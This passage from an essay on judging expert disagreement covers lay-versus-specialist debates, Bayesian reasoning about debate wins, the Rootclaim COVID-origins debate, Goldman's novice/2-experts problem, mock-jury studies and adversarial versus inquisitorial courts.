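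A second disadvantage is that specialists hedge, as the same study illustrates. Antibodies fade, and the researchers took the blood more than a year after the illnesses, so they wrote that they couldn't rule out earlier infections. The caveat was honest, but an opponent can quote it as an admission, and an audience may think that a speaker who says "almost certainly not" is less sure than one who says "definitely."

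The layperson may also be better prepared for the debate. Someone who debates evolution every month knows which questions make biologists stumble. A biologist has probably spent those months studying one group of beetles, and may have to answer questions about radioactive dating and the Big Bang without having thought about either since college.

A written debate gives the specialist more time to answer, but it also gives the other side more time to produce claims. Alexander complains that opponents of the main papers on COVID-19's natural origin keep citing new papers, often by people in unrelated fields, that supposedly debunk the main ones. The original researchers are too busy to answer every one, so an outsider sees more and more unanswered criticism. He admits that he used to do much the same to defenders of a psychological theory he thought was wrong, and that people who are right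 have to do it too. A long list of unanswered criticisms is therefore poor evidence either way.

### What a lay win is worth

Suppose that specialists are right in nine out of ten disputes with laypeople, and that a layperson wins 80 percent of debates when right and 40 percent when wrong. In 100 debates, the layperson is right in 10 and wins 8 of them, and is wrong in 90 and wins 36 of them. The layperson is therefore right in only 8 of 44 wins. After a lay win, a listener should raise the probability that the layperson is right from 10 percent to about 18 percent, which still leaves the specialist more likely to be right.

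Under the earlier rule for updating odds, a layperson's win should change this listener's mind only if laypeople win more than nine times as often when they are right as when they are wrong. The table shows the results for other figures.

| Chance beforehand that the layperson is right | Lay wins when right | Lay wins when wrong | Chance after a lay win | Chance after a lay loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
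| 10% | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 80% | 40% | 18% | 4% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% | 2% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 80% | 40% | 57% | 18% |

The first row is roughly the crowd that Gorgias describes, which an orator can win over whatever the truth is. The fourth might be an audience of doctors, who would rarely believe a false claim about medicine. Socrates' step 2 matters so much because the same speaker's win is worthless as evidence in front of the crowd but fairly strong evidence in front of the doctors. In the fifth row, the specialist's view started at 99 percent, so even the doctors' verdict isn't enough to make the layperson more likely to be right. In the last row, specialists are right only six times in ten, so a modest win is enough.

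Listeners also tend to hear about only some debates. Suppose a layperson who is wrong debates five specialists, with a 40 percent chance of beating each, and posts only the best result online. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one win is 92 percent. A layperson who was right would almost always have a win to post too. A posted win should therefore raise the listener's estimate of the chance that the layperson is right only from 10 percent to about 11.

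### When it is sensible not to follow an argument

A listener who found the layperson's arguments convincing may think these numbers are too cautious. In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander explains why he distrusts his own sense of being convinced. He read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around collisions and near misses between planets, and thought Velikovsky was obviously right. Then he read the critics and thought they were obviously right, until he read the replies to the critics. He concluded that false arguments about ancient history could sound as good to him as true ones, so how convincing they sounded was no evidence and he did better to believe the historians. He thinks that people who ignore a clever argument they can't refute are often being sensible.

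The figures above support him. A listener would be right in 90 debates out of 100 by always believing the specialist, but in only 62 by always believing the winner (the 8 that a correct layperson wins and the 54 that a correct specialist wins). Some listeners could do better than either by studying the arguments, but only if they can tell good ones from bad.

One objection to this policy is that it protects mistaken authorities. Alfred Wegener was a meteorologist when he proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea for about half a century. Laypeople who followed Alexander's advice would have rejected it too, but if they had believed persuasive outsiders instead, they would also have accepted many theories as wrong as Velikovsky's. Geologists, who could judge the evidence, were the people who needed to listen to Wegener, and new evidence from the sea floor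 eventually convinced them.

The case for deferring to specialists depends on their being honest about what they think, and sometimes they aren't. According to Alexander, leaked messages from early in the pandemic showed virologists privately putting the odds of a laboratory origin at about 50-50 while trying to keep the public from taking the idea seriously. Anyone who deferred to them would have been far too confident in a natural origin. Deferring is still a good default for someone who can't check specialists' claims, but evidence that they are hiding their doubts is a good reason to stop assuming they are right nine times in ten.

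Alexander's policy also requires people to know which subjects they can't judge. Ethan Meyers and colleagues tested a way to help with this, described in Science in Poland's *Scientists urge ‘Socrates method of debate’ to expose ignorance*. They asked several thousand Americans for their opinions on economic questions, such as whether to bring back the gold standard. They then had people try to explain the subject, without telling them how well they had done. People became less confident in their opinions afterwards. When the researchers showed them what economists and ordinary people thought, they moved toward the economists more than a comparison group did. Members of the comparison group who changed their minds were as likely to follow the ordinary people as the economists. In this they resembled Gorgias' crowd, and asking people to explain a subject seems to make them somewhat less like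 it.

### Should specialists accept these debates?

In February 2014, Bill Nye, an engineer who had presented a children's science program, debated the creationist Ken Ham at Ham's Creation Museum in Kentucky. Some scientists had urged Nye not to go, because sharing a stage would make creationism look like a respectable scientific position, but he wanted to draw attention to science education. He seems to have done well. About nine in ten voters in an open poll said he had won, even though the poll was on the website Christian Today. But Ham said soon afterward that publicity from the debate had helped him raise money for a full-size Noah's ark. When asked what would change their minds, Nye said evidence would, and Ham said nobody would ever convince him that the Bible wasn't true.

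In June 2023, the vaccine scientist Peter Hotez turned down a debate with Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent critic of vaccines who later became US health secretary. The podcaster Joe Rogan had offered $100,000 to a charity of Hotez's choice if he debated Kennedy on Rogan's show, with no time limit, and other people's pledges raised the total above $1 million. Hotez offered to come on the show without Kennedy. He said scientists don't normally settle questions in public debates, and this one would turn into *The Jerry Springer Show*.

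His first reason is true but a little beside the point, since Rogan's listeners were trying to decide what to believe, and they don't read virology journals. The second is stronger, because a specialist who expects a Gish gallop can reasonably think that listeners will learn more from an interview. Another problem is false balance, which the psychologist Michał Białek, one of Meyers's co-authors, raises in Science in Poland. If a program invites one vaccine specialist and one opponent of vaccines, the audience may conclude that specialists are evenly divided.

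When a challenge comes with prize money, a specialist's refusal looks worse than it is. In Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, Alexander recalls that a Holocaust-denial group once offered $50,000 for proof that the Holocaust happened. An Auschwitz survivor testified that he had seen his family led to the gas chambers. The group refused to pay until he sued. If nobody had taken up the offer, the group could have boasted that its challenge was unbeaten. Most specialists turn down most challenges, whether or not they are right, because they have other things to do and the person who sets the challenge often controls the terms. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence that the specialist has no answer.

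Still, Alexander thinks the policy of refusing to debate has failed. He cites polling in which 66 percent of Americans believed that COVID-19 came from a laboratory and 16 percent believed it had a natural origin. He questions why specialists should keep avoiding debates for fear of spreading an idea that most people already accept.

Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch tested what happens when specialists stay away, in six online experiments with 1,773 people that they published in 2019. Five were about vaccination and one was about climate change. Participants in Germany or the United States heard or read an interview with someone who denied the science. In the version about a vaccine for an invented disease, he argued that nobody should have to take it unless it was 100 percent safe. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions:

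- **No reply.** The advocate for science was absent.
- **Facts.** The advocate answered on the subject itself, for instance with the vaccine's safety record.
- **Technique.** The advocate pointed out the trick in the argument, for instance that no medical product can be 100 percent safe, so the demand is impossible to meet.
- **Both.** The advocate gave the facts and also exposed the technique.

Overall, the discussions worsened people's attitudes toward vaccination or climate action by 0.32 standard deviations and reduced their intention to act by 0.21. The damage was greatest when nobody replied. Compared with silence, an advocate's presence improved attitudes by 0.49 standard deviations and intentions by 0.57. Facts and technique each helped, but the researchers found no clear benefit from combining them. They also found no sign that replying backfired, even among people who already distrusted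 vaccines. Those people seemed to benefit most, gaining 12 to 15 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 5 to 7 for people who trusted vaccines. Schmid and Betsch call such comparisons between groups only suggestive. Brewminate's *Talking to science deniers is not entirely hopeless* notes that the researchers whose work made people worry about backfiring now think others exaggerated the risk.

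In five of the six experiments, the discussion usually left people worse off even when the advocate replied. Schmid and Betsch therefore say that the specialist should refuse if that would cancel the debate. Their advice makes Nye's decision to debate Ham look doubtful, since the event needed an opponent. It also counts against leaving Kennedy unanswered, because he had already made his case on Rogan's show.

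But the experiments don't show that Hotez should have debated him. The advocates gave one prepared reply to one short interview, and nobody interrupted them or made dozens of further claims. Those conditions were closer to the separate interview Hotez offered than to the debate he refused. The researchers also measured opinions immediately afterward, so they don't know whether the benefit lasts.

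### The Rootclaim debate

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur who sold a fraud-detection company to PayPal for $169 million, founded a project called Rootclaim. It tries to answer disputed questions by assigning a probability to each piece of evidence and combining them with Bayes' theorem. Wilf offers to bet $100,000 on any of Rootclaim's conclusions, one of which is that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, who describes himself as a physics student, programmer and mountaineer, accepted that bet. He thought the virus had passed to people from animals at the city's Huanan market. He had no debating experience, and the stake was a large part of what he owned.

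They held the debate between 2023 and 2024, under terms that removed many of the specialist's usual disadvantages. The three sessions covered the early cases, the virus's genes, and how to weigh the evidence. In each, both sides had an hour and a half to present their arguments, followed by about three hours of questions from the judges and each other. They exchanged slides ten days before each session and answered written questions two days before. For the session on genetics, the biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin took Wilf's place.

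Both sides agreed on the judges and paid them $5,000 each for about 100 hours of work. Will Van Treuren had a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer was an applied mathematician who had worked on viruses. Miller guessed that a smart, unbiased judge would side with him four times out of five, so he put the chance of losing both votes at 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent. This estimate was probably too low, because the two judges' verdicts weren't independent.

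The debate was long enough for each side to answer several rounds of replies. Miller argued that it would be a great coincidence for a laboratory leak to show up first at a market selling wild animals. Wilf replied that the market was crowded and badly ventilated, so one infected visitor could have started a large outbreak there. Miller answered that cases at the market had doubled about every three and a half days, as they did elsewhere. Wilf pointed to later outbreaks at seafood markets in places that had eliminated the virus, and Miller traced the best-known one, in Beijing, to imported frozen fish. In a one-hour debate, listeners might have heard only the first two arguments and thought Wilf had answered Miller.

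Both judges ruled for Miller, explaining their decisions in reports of about 10,000 and 30,000 words. Alexander had been undecided, and by the end he thought a natural origin was 90 percent likely. On the prediction site Manifold, bettors first gave the laboratory side a 70 percent chance of winning the debate, then moved steadily toward Miller as the videos appeared. A separate market on the virus's origin moved much less, from about 70 percent for a laboratory leak to 60 percent. As Astral Codex Ten notes, some bettors may have thought Miller was a great debater who was wrong, or most bettors may not have watched the debate.

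Wilf praised the judges' effort but didn't accept their conclusion, and Rootclaim's next analysis gave a laboratory origin an even higher probability. He had made his numbers less extreme to allow for errors in his own reasoning. For example, he used one in 20 as the chance that one unusual feature of the virus arose naturally, though he thought he could have used one in a million. Miller made no such allowance, and said there was a one in 10,000 chance that a leak would first appear at the market. In *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) complained that when the judges couldn't decide between the two sides, they roughly averaged them, which favored whoever had given the more extreme numbers and, if he was right, was partly why he lost.

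The judges described their reasoning differently. Stansifer doubted that a calculation was a suitable method and included one mainly because he had criticized Rootclaim's. Van Treuren reached the same answer intuitively and with numbers. In response to the point about overconfidence, Alexander cut the weight he gave the market evidence from a factor of 10,000 to 500, but still favored a natural origin. In *COVID origins debate*, Wilf (2024) replied that Alexander hadn't had time to understand the analysis.

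Wilf also thought that Miller's skill had obscured the evidence. Miller seemed to remember every detail of every study and had slides ready for almost any challenge. A debater like that can win many small points without being right about the main one. Alexander imagines a skeptic who suggests that a man who reported a UFO was drunk. The believer then proves that the man is a devout Muslim who never drinks. The skeptic has lost the point, but visiting aliens are still very unlikely. Wilf wants future debates to be in writing, with more feedback from the judges along the way. He offered Miller a rematch, but Miller declined. Miller said the debate had been a rare chance to make money by debunking a conspiracy theory, and that he didn't know what else it was good for.

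Miller's win is a good reason not to equate credentials with knowledge, but it isn't a case of a layperson beating specialists. Neither he nor Wilf was a virologist, and Miller was defending the view that most of the 168 experts in a survey preferred. Wilf conceded in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone else in the world. So the judges, who knew some of the science, preferred the debater who knew more, as Socrates and Gorgias would both have predicted.

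Nobody can yet say for certain whether Miller was right. The physicist Michael Weissman, among others, still disagrees with the verdict. He argues that the virus was probably spreading in Wuhan before the first cases linked to the market, and thinks a laboratory origin is much more likely (Weissman, 2026). People with relevant credentials also disagree with each other. In a debate hosted by the news site Zeteo, the virologist Angela Rasmussen defended a natural origin against Ashish Jha, who had coordinated President Biden's COVID-19 response.

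In August 2026, Alexander revealed in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* that he had won $250,000 by betting that two more years of evidence wouldn't persuade skilled forecasters of the laboratory theory. Miller won a similar amount. But Alexander admits he was betting at least as much on people rarely changing their minds about old controversies as on the theory being false.

He would like to see more debates like this one, and says he learned more from watching it for 15 hours than he would have from 15 hours of research alone. He also explains why the format would be hard to use against Ham. The two sides had to agree on judges who understood the science and hadn't made up their minds. In a debate about whether the earth is flat, the flat-earth side would object to any competent judge because that judge would already know the answer, and an undecided judge would be too strange to trust.

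## A judge who cannot check the claims

Jurors usually have less scientific training than the two judges in the Rootclaim debate, and less time to study the question. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) describes American trials over whether the weed killer Roundup causes cancer. The two sides' scientists contradicted each other, and some juries found for the plaintiff and others for the manufacturer. Hans quotes the judge Learned Hand, who asked in 1901 how jurors could choose between two such experts when courts need experts only because jurors lack the knowledge to decide for themselves.

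The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls this the novice/2-experts problem. Two people who both claim to be experts disagree, and a novice must decide which of them to trust. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert roughly as someone who has far more true beliefs about a subject than most people do, and who can use them to answer new questions. A scientist can size up a colleague by comparing the colleague's answers with her own. A novice has no answers of his own, or none that he trusts, so he needs some other evidence. According to Ribeiro, in *No Need to Toss a Coin*, skeptics think that non-experts can never justifiably choose between conflicting scientific witnesses. Goldman is a little more hopeful, and suggests five kinds of evidence:

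1. The arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's.
2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Appraisals of the two experts by people who can judge expertise, including their degrees and other credentials.
4. Signs of interest or bias.
5. The experts' track records.

### Claims a novice can check

Suppose Ana and Ben each bring an engineer to the town council. Ana's engineer says that the reservoir kept falling in January, that the water pressure inside the dam is too high, and that pressure like this means a leak. A council member can look up the January water level. Goldman calls such a claim exoteric, meaning that a novice can check it. The claim about pressure is esoteric, because only a specialist can read the gauges properly. The council member also can't judge whether pressure like this means a leak, so even if she accepted the first two claims, she wouldn't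 know how strongly they support the conclusion.

Goldman distinguishes two ways an expert's argument might still give her a reason to believe its conclusion. She has direct justification if she has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. The winter water level offers her this kind of justification. She has indirect justification if she can't follow the argument but infers from the way the engineer argues that he knows more than his opponent, and is therefore more likely to be right.

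People can easily think they have direct justification when they don't. Jones and Haga (2025), in *You Understand, So I Understand*, tested an effect in which people who hear that an expert understands something feel that they understand it too, even if the scientific information is fake. In a mock court hearing with 396 participants, the effect also made the expert witness seem more credible. A council member who leaves the meeting feeling that she understands dams may feel that way only because she heard from someone who does.

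### Does the better debater know more?

Goldman's suggestion about indirect justification is the part of his paper that bears most on debate. He imagines that whenever the second expert offers evidence, the first has an apparent rebuttal, while the second never manages to rebut the first. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct. But Goldman thinks this pattern, which he calls dialectical superiority, is some evidence that the first expert knows more. A judge keeping a flow would notice the same pattern and treat the dropped arguments as true. Goldman's novice draws a more cautious conclusion, which needs three premises:

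1. The novice can tell that the first expert answered the second's arguments and that the second didn't answer the first's.
2. The best explanation for this is that the first expert knows more about the subject.
3. The expert who knows more is more likely to be right on the disputed question.

The first premise is harder to satisfy than it looks. Say Ben's engineer points out that the pressure gauges in the dam have been steady all year. Ana's engineer could reply that the gauges sit too high to register a leak at the base, or that they were installed in a dry year and so would stay steady even if the dam leaked. The first reply would be a serious objection if true, and the second is nonsense, but they sound much alike to the council member. If she counts both as rebuttals, an engineer can do well just by always having a reply.

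His opponent can point out that the reply is nonsense, but the judge can't check that claim either. It helps if the debaters continue until they reach something she can check, such as the position of the gauges on the dam's drawings, or until one of them contradicts himself. But then she is relying on direct justification again.

As for the second premise, a good performance can have other explanations. Goldman says that quick and smooth replies are a much weaker sign of knowledge than the pattern of rebuttals, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that an expert's demeanor is least trustworthy where people pay a lot for it, as lawyers do. Demeanor can also work against an expert, as *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* reports that people find evidence less persuasive when the expert giving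 it is dislikable. Silence doesn't always mean ignorance either, since an honest engineer may say he would have to look at the gauges again when a less scrupulous one would make up an answer.

The third premise is usually true, but Goldman himself makes a distinction that weakens it. A field's primary questions are about its subject, such as whether the dam leaks. Its secondary questions are about the existing evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. Someone can know the literature thoroughly and still be wrong about most of the primary questions. This knowledge is also the most useful kind in a debate, because it lets a debater anticipate the other side's evidence and prepare a reply. Wilf had much the same complaint about Miller.

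Even if the second and third premises are fairly reliable, the conclusion is weak. Suppose the better performer knows more in 70 percent of debates, and the expert who knows more is right in 70 percent of disagreements. The better performer is then right 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7, plus 0.3 × 0.3 for the debates in which the less knowledgeable expert performed better and was right). A council member who knew nothing else should raise their confidence in the better performer from 50 percent to 58 percent.

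In *Experts*, Grundmann doubts that performance in debate deserves substantial weight. A quack may debate as well as a real expert, or better. Performance would be a reliable sign of expertise if the novice counted only good objections and correct answers, but the novice would have to be an expert to recognize them.

Grundmann's example is a German talk show from January 2019. The European Union limits nitrogen oxides in the air to 40 micrograms per cubic meter, and German cities were considering bans on diesel cars to meet the limit. The lung specialist Dieter Köhler argued that such small amounts couldn't be dangerous, because smokers inhale vastly more and don't die within months. He was quick-witted, and his argument appealed to common sense. His opponent, the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann, argued awkwardly and cited one study after another. Both were professors, and the audience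 didn't know what to think. But Köhler ran a hospital and had never done research on nitrogen oxides. Wichmann had done such research, and the great majority of researchers agreed with him. Grundmann says viewers could have found all this on Wikipedia.

This is a good example of how misleading quickness can be, but Goldman had already warned about that. It does less damage to his main suggestion, which concerns which expert can answer the other. Performance probably deserves more weight in a long written exchange, where both experts have time to look things up and neither can win by charm. Grundmann is right that it deserves very little on a talk show.

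### Agreement, credentials and bias

If the council member can't judge the engineers by their arguments, she could ask what other engineers think. Goldman warns her against simply counting heads. A guru may have a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, and their agreement adds nothing to his word. In general, when a second expert agrees with a first, the extra evidence is this likelihood ratio:

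*chance that the second agrees if the first is right ÷ chance that the second agrees if the first is wrong*

A blind follower always agrees, so the ratio is 1. It is also 1 for someone who agrees 40 percent of the time whether the first expert is right or wrong. But if a second engineer checks the first one's report for mistakes, and agrees with 90 percent of correct reports and 60 percent of incorrect ones, the ratio is 1.5. So a second expert can add evidence without starting from scratch, as long as he would sometimes have caught the mistake.

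This is why a small group can outweigh a large one. Suppose each engineer's opinion has a ratio of 1.5. If fifty engineers think the dam is sound because they all trust the same professor, their opinions count as one. Three engineers who each inspected it separately and think it leaks have a combined ratio of about 3.4. The council member should be 69 percent confident in a leak, even though the vote was 50 to 3 against a leak.

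The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people can assume experts are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because experts in the same field have often learned from the same few people. He thinks counting experts is most useful when nearly all the other experts are on one side, and that a modest majority is often weak evidence.

Credentials are a kind of agreement too, because a university grants degrees to people who have mastered the methods and facts it considers basic. They usually can't settle a dispute when both experts have them. Novices also don't always favor the expert with the better credentials. In *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility*, mock jurors were more likely to accept an insanity defense after reading testimony from an expert with a master's degree than from a more experienced one with a PhD. They may have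 taken the better-qualified witness for a hired gun.

A novice can often assess an expert's bias more easily than the expert's competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations, 38 percent reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the difference might arise because companies choose to study their most promising drugs. Still, a reader who knows nothing else about a favorable report should trust it less if a drug company paid for it. A bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding, is much harder to notice because the other experts a novice might consult will have it too.

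Grundmann thinks agreement is the best of these signs but that using it is circular, since a novice has to know who the experts are before counting how many agree. He suggests starting with membership in the scientific community. Science selects its members by training and open competition, and rewards them for finding each other's mistakes. If it is working properly, most members should be at least minimally competent, and the view of a large majority of them is the best guide to the truth. A layperson should stop relying on the majority after learning, for instance, that the field excludes dissenters, as Soviet biology did under Trofim Lysenko.

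This is sensible advice about nitrogen oxides. It is less helpful if researchers are evenly divided, or if the question is too local for anyone else to have studied, as a question about one town's dam may be.

### When both experts must make a prediction

Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. To explain how a novice could know that the expert's earlier answers were right, he says that a claim can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Hardly anyone today could work out whether this is true, but on that day anybody in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see.

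Imagine that a museum owns an undated chronicle that mentions the sun going dark over the town. One astronomer says this happened in 1241 and another says 1263. The curator can't follow either calculation, and all the witnesses are dead. But both astronomers say their methods also work for future eclipses, so she asks each of them to write down when the next one will begin over the museum. The first writes 10:42 on a morning in March, and the second writes a date three weeks later. On the March morning, the curator goes outside with eclipse glasses, and at 10:42 the edge of the sun disappears.

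She still knows no astronomy, but she now has an excellent reason to think that the first astronomer can calculate eclipses and the second can't. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the next eclipse could have come on any day in the next three years, a guess would have had about one chance in 1,100 of naming the right day, let alone the minute. She should therefore favor 1241, though with less confidence than she has in the astronomer's ability to predict eclipses, because dating a medieval eclipse also depends on how much the earth's rotation has slowed since then. Someone who predicts next year's eclipses very well could be wrong about that.

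The test worked because the two astronomers made different predictions. If both had written 10:42, she would have learned that both were competent, but not which of them was right about the chronicle. The test also depended on the astronomers doing their own calculations. In 1504 Christopher Columbus, stranded in Jamaica, impressed the islanders by announcing a lunar eclipse that he had looked up in an almanac. Today the second astronomer could do the same with a phone. A correct prediction shows that someone has access to good information, but they may not be able to produce it themselves.

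Goldman also mentions doctors and mechanics, because a novice can see whether the patient recovers or the car starts. An expert whose record has been checked can vouch for students and colleagues, so a few checked records may support trust in many other experts. But a juror can't investigate a witness's past predictions. Grundmann adds that history, philosophy and mathematics don't make predictions of this kind, and that many scientific predictions come true only in a laboratory, where a layperson wouldn't know what to look for. Martire, Neal and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Insights for Judging Expertise and Implications for Adversarial Legal Contexts*, make a related distinction between "show-it" and "know-it" expertise, which differ in how visible, measurable and immediate the results are. Expert witnesses presumably cause the most trouble in court when nobody there will be able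 to see the results of their work.

### Two experts, one of whom wants you to be wrong

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, tested how well novices do when two informed people compete for their trust. They gave students math problems from a college entrance exam, each with two possible answers and a 60-second time limit. Students won 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave a problem blank.

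Before each problem, the researchers picked two participants at random to be "experts" and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned 50 cents for every student who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every student who answered wrongly. The other expert's payments were the reverse. The students knew about these payments but didn't know which expert was which. Each expert could tell the truth or lie, and an experimenter read their answers aloud so that nobody could judge them by their voices.

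In the basic version, the experts could only say "a" or "b." In other versions, the researchers fined them for lying, or checked their statements and replaced false ones with the correct answer. In another, the two experts exchanged written reasons up to three times, and the students read the transcript. The table shows estimated average earnings per problem, in cents. "Weaker" students had math scores below the group's median, and "hard" problems were ones fewer than half of the students solved on their own.

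| Condition | Weaker students | Stronger students | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Experts say only "a" or "b" | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| $1 fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| $15 fine for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| Researchers correct every lie | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| Experts exchange reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |

(A student who answered everything and got 57 percent right would average 7 cents, and one who got 85 percent right would average 35. The estimate of 53 cents is above the possible maximum because it comes from a statistical model.)

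Competition alone did not help the weaker students. If one expert says "a" and the other says "b," a student who can't solve the problem learns nothing. The small improvement on hard problems may have come from cases where both experts told the truth, since students tended to trust two opponents who agreed.

Fines helped a great deal. With 11 students, an expert who fooled all of them would earn $5.50, so a $15 fine made lying unprofitable. Lying could still be profitable with a $1 fine, and Boudreau and McCubbins expected that fine to work less well, but it worked nearly as well. Checking half of the statements at random gave erratic results, so no single figure from those tests deserves much weight. On hard problems, students lost 9 cents on average with checking alone, earned 43 cents when the researchers added a $1 fine for lies they caught, and earned only 14 cents when that fine was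 $2.

Boudreau and McCubbins say that exchanging reasons closed the gap between weaker and stronger students. That is generous, because the gap was 7 cents both with no experts and when the experts exchanged reasons. Only the first was statistically reliable, because the researchers could estimate it more precisely. The table does show that both groups did much better with reasons than without. The "weaker" students also weren't very weak, since some scored at the 87th percentile nationally.

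On hard problems, however, reading the experts' reasons was no better than hearing "a" or "b," at 12 cents compared with 13. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasons were too difficult to follow or that the experts just accused each other of lying. The reasons seem to have helped when students could check them, which Goldman calls direct justification. The experiment doesn't test his idea about indirect justification, because both experts had seen the answer and differed only in whether they wanted the students to get it right.

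The fines would also be harder to apply outside the laboratory. The researchers knew the answers, so they could punish every lie. A court can punish perjury only if someone proves it, and an expert who sincerely believes something false hasn't lied.

### Do opposing experts help jurors?

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told judges to keep unreliable science out of trials. The justices thought that cross-examination and opposing evidence would protect the jury from any that got through. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera spent much of the next thirty years testing this assumption and summarizes the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

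Judges who read about a proposed expert witness's study were as willing to admit it when it had a serious flaw, such as a missing control group, as when it was sound. Lawyers didn't spot the difference either, and 95 percent said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony whether the study was good or bad. Mock jurors missed the same flaws. A well-informed cross-examination helped them recognize a missing control group, but not a psychological test that gave unreliable results.

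Opposing experts mostly made jurors doubt both experts. This doesn't help a jury find the truth, because the expert with the sound study loses as much trust as the one with the flawed study. Kovera found an exception when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws and explain why they undermined the conclusion. This probably worked because it let jurors understand a criticism that normally takes expertise to follow.

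Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, got a better result from cross-examination. They assigned 192 students to 32 mock juries, which heard a case about whether industrial chemicals had caused a worker's colon cancer. One expert described a well-designed study on rats, and the other described one that had no control group, gave the rats unrealistic doses and hadn't passed peer review. The researchers switched which side had the good study, so that jurors' sympathies for the worker or the company couldn't explain the results.

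All the jurors heard lawyers attack both experts over their credentials and fees. Half also heard a lawyer explain the flaws in the weaker study, and these jurors were more confident in the verdict that the stronger study supported. Discussing the case then made them more accurate. On a six-point scale, their average rating of the stronger expert's credibility rose from 4.5 to 5.1 during the discussion, while their rating of the weaker expert's fell from 4.5 to 3.5, so they hadn't just become more suspicious of both experts. Among jurors who had heard only about credentials and fees, discussion seemed to make those who disliked thinking hard slightly less accurate.

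In the jury room, however, juries were more likely to agree on the better-supported verdict when the jurors who already favored it talked more about the experts' backgrounds and less about the science. Some jurors apparently reached the right conclusion from the evidence and then persuaded the others with arguments that were easier to follow. Even so, only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on that verdict.

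Opposing experts also have a clear effect when they bring new evidence. In a mock trial with 1,716 adults, Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, had a defense expert answer the prosecution's fingerprint expert. In one version, the defense expert explained that fingerprint comparison is fallible in general. In others, he had examined the print and said that it was unsuitable for comparison, or that it wasn't the defendant's. All three made jurors think less of the prosecution's evidence, and the two based on a new examination had the largest effect. The effect depended on whether jurors worried more about convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one. A defense expert who examined the print badly might have the same effect, so the study shows that opposing experts can change jurors' minds, but not that they make jurors more accurate.

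Researchers usually can't check real verdicts against the truth, so they often compare them with what the judge would have decided. According to Hans, judges agreed with juries in 78 percent of cases in an American study from the 1960s. This agreement is reassuring only if judges understand the evidence, and very few federal judges studied science or technology in college.

### Adversarial and inquisitorial courts

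American and English courts are mostly adversarial. Each side finds its own evidence, hires its own experts and challenges the other side's. In the inquisitorial systems common in continental Europe, the judge directs more of the investigation and usually appoints the expert. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared the two approaches in a series of experiments, collected in *Procedural Justice* (1975).

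Some of their results favored the adversarial approach. When the researchers led people to expect that a defendant was in the wrong, that expectation influenced their verdicts less if two opposing advocates presented the facts than if one neutral person did. Participants also tended to think adversarial procedures were fairer, even when they lost.

In another experiment, with less favorable results, law students played lawyers who could pay to uncover more facts about a case. Those who represented a single client searched harder when the early facts were against that client, which made the evidence look more evenly balanced than it was. The extra searching helps a client with a weak case and might occasionally uncover something important, but it gives the judge a distorted sample of the facts.

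In *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), Thibaut and Walker later recommended giving a neutral third party control of the process when the aim is to find the truth, and giving the disputants control when the aim is to divide something fairly between people whose interests conflict. Many trials have both aims. For example, a jury may have to decide whether a chemical caused someone's cancer before it can decide who should pay.

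The distortion is likely to be worse with expert witnesses, because lawyers can choose them. If 95 of 100 engineers who had studied the dam thought it leaked, Ben could still hire one of the other five, and the council would hear from one engineer on each side. It would never learn how the other 98 were divided, which Grundmann would consider the most useful fact. If the council appointed an engineer itself, it would probably get one of the 95, but nobody on the council could tell if that engineer made a mistake. The council could reduce both risks by appointing its own engineer, asking how opinion in the field is divided, and letting Ana's and Ben's engineers question the answer.

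## When competition between advocates brings out the truth

A council that can't find a neutral engineer has to get its facts from Ana and Ben, who each want a particular answer. Economists and computer scientists have modeled this situation mathematically. The debaters in these models care only about winning, so any truth the judge learns has to come from the rules and the conflict between them.

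### Advocates who can hide facts but not forge them

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the old idea that competition between interested parties brings out everything a decision-maker needs to know. In its model, the parties can prove what they know or keep quiet, but they can't lie. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) explains that a seller could prove that a product meets one standard without mentioning a stricter one that it fails.

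Sometimes a single advocate is enough to bring out the truth. Suppose the council knows only that a dam leaks between 0 and 10 liters a second. Ben has measured the leak and wants the council to think it is small. If he proves only that it is no more than 8, a shrewd council will reason that he would have proved a lower limit if he could, and conclude that the leak is 8. Ben therefore does best to prove the lowest limit he can, which is the true figure. But this works only if the council knows what Ben wants and what he was able to measure.

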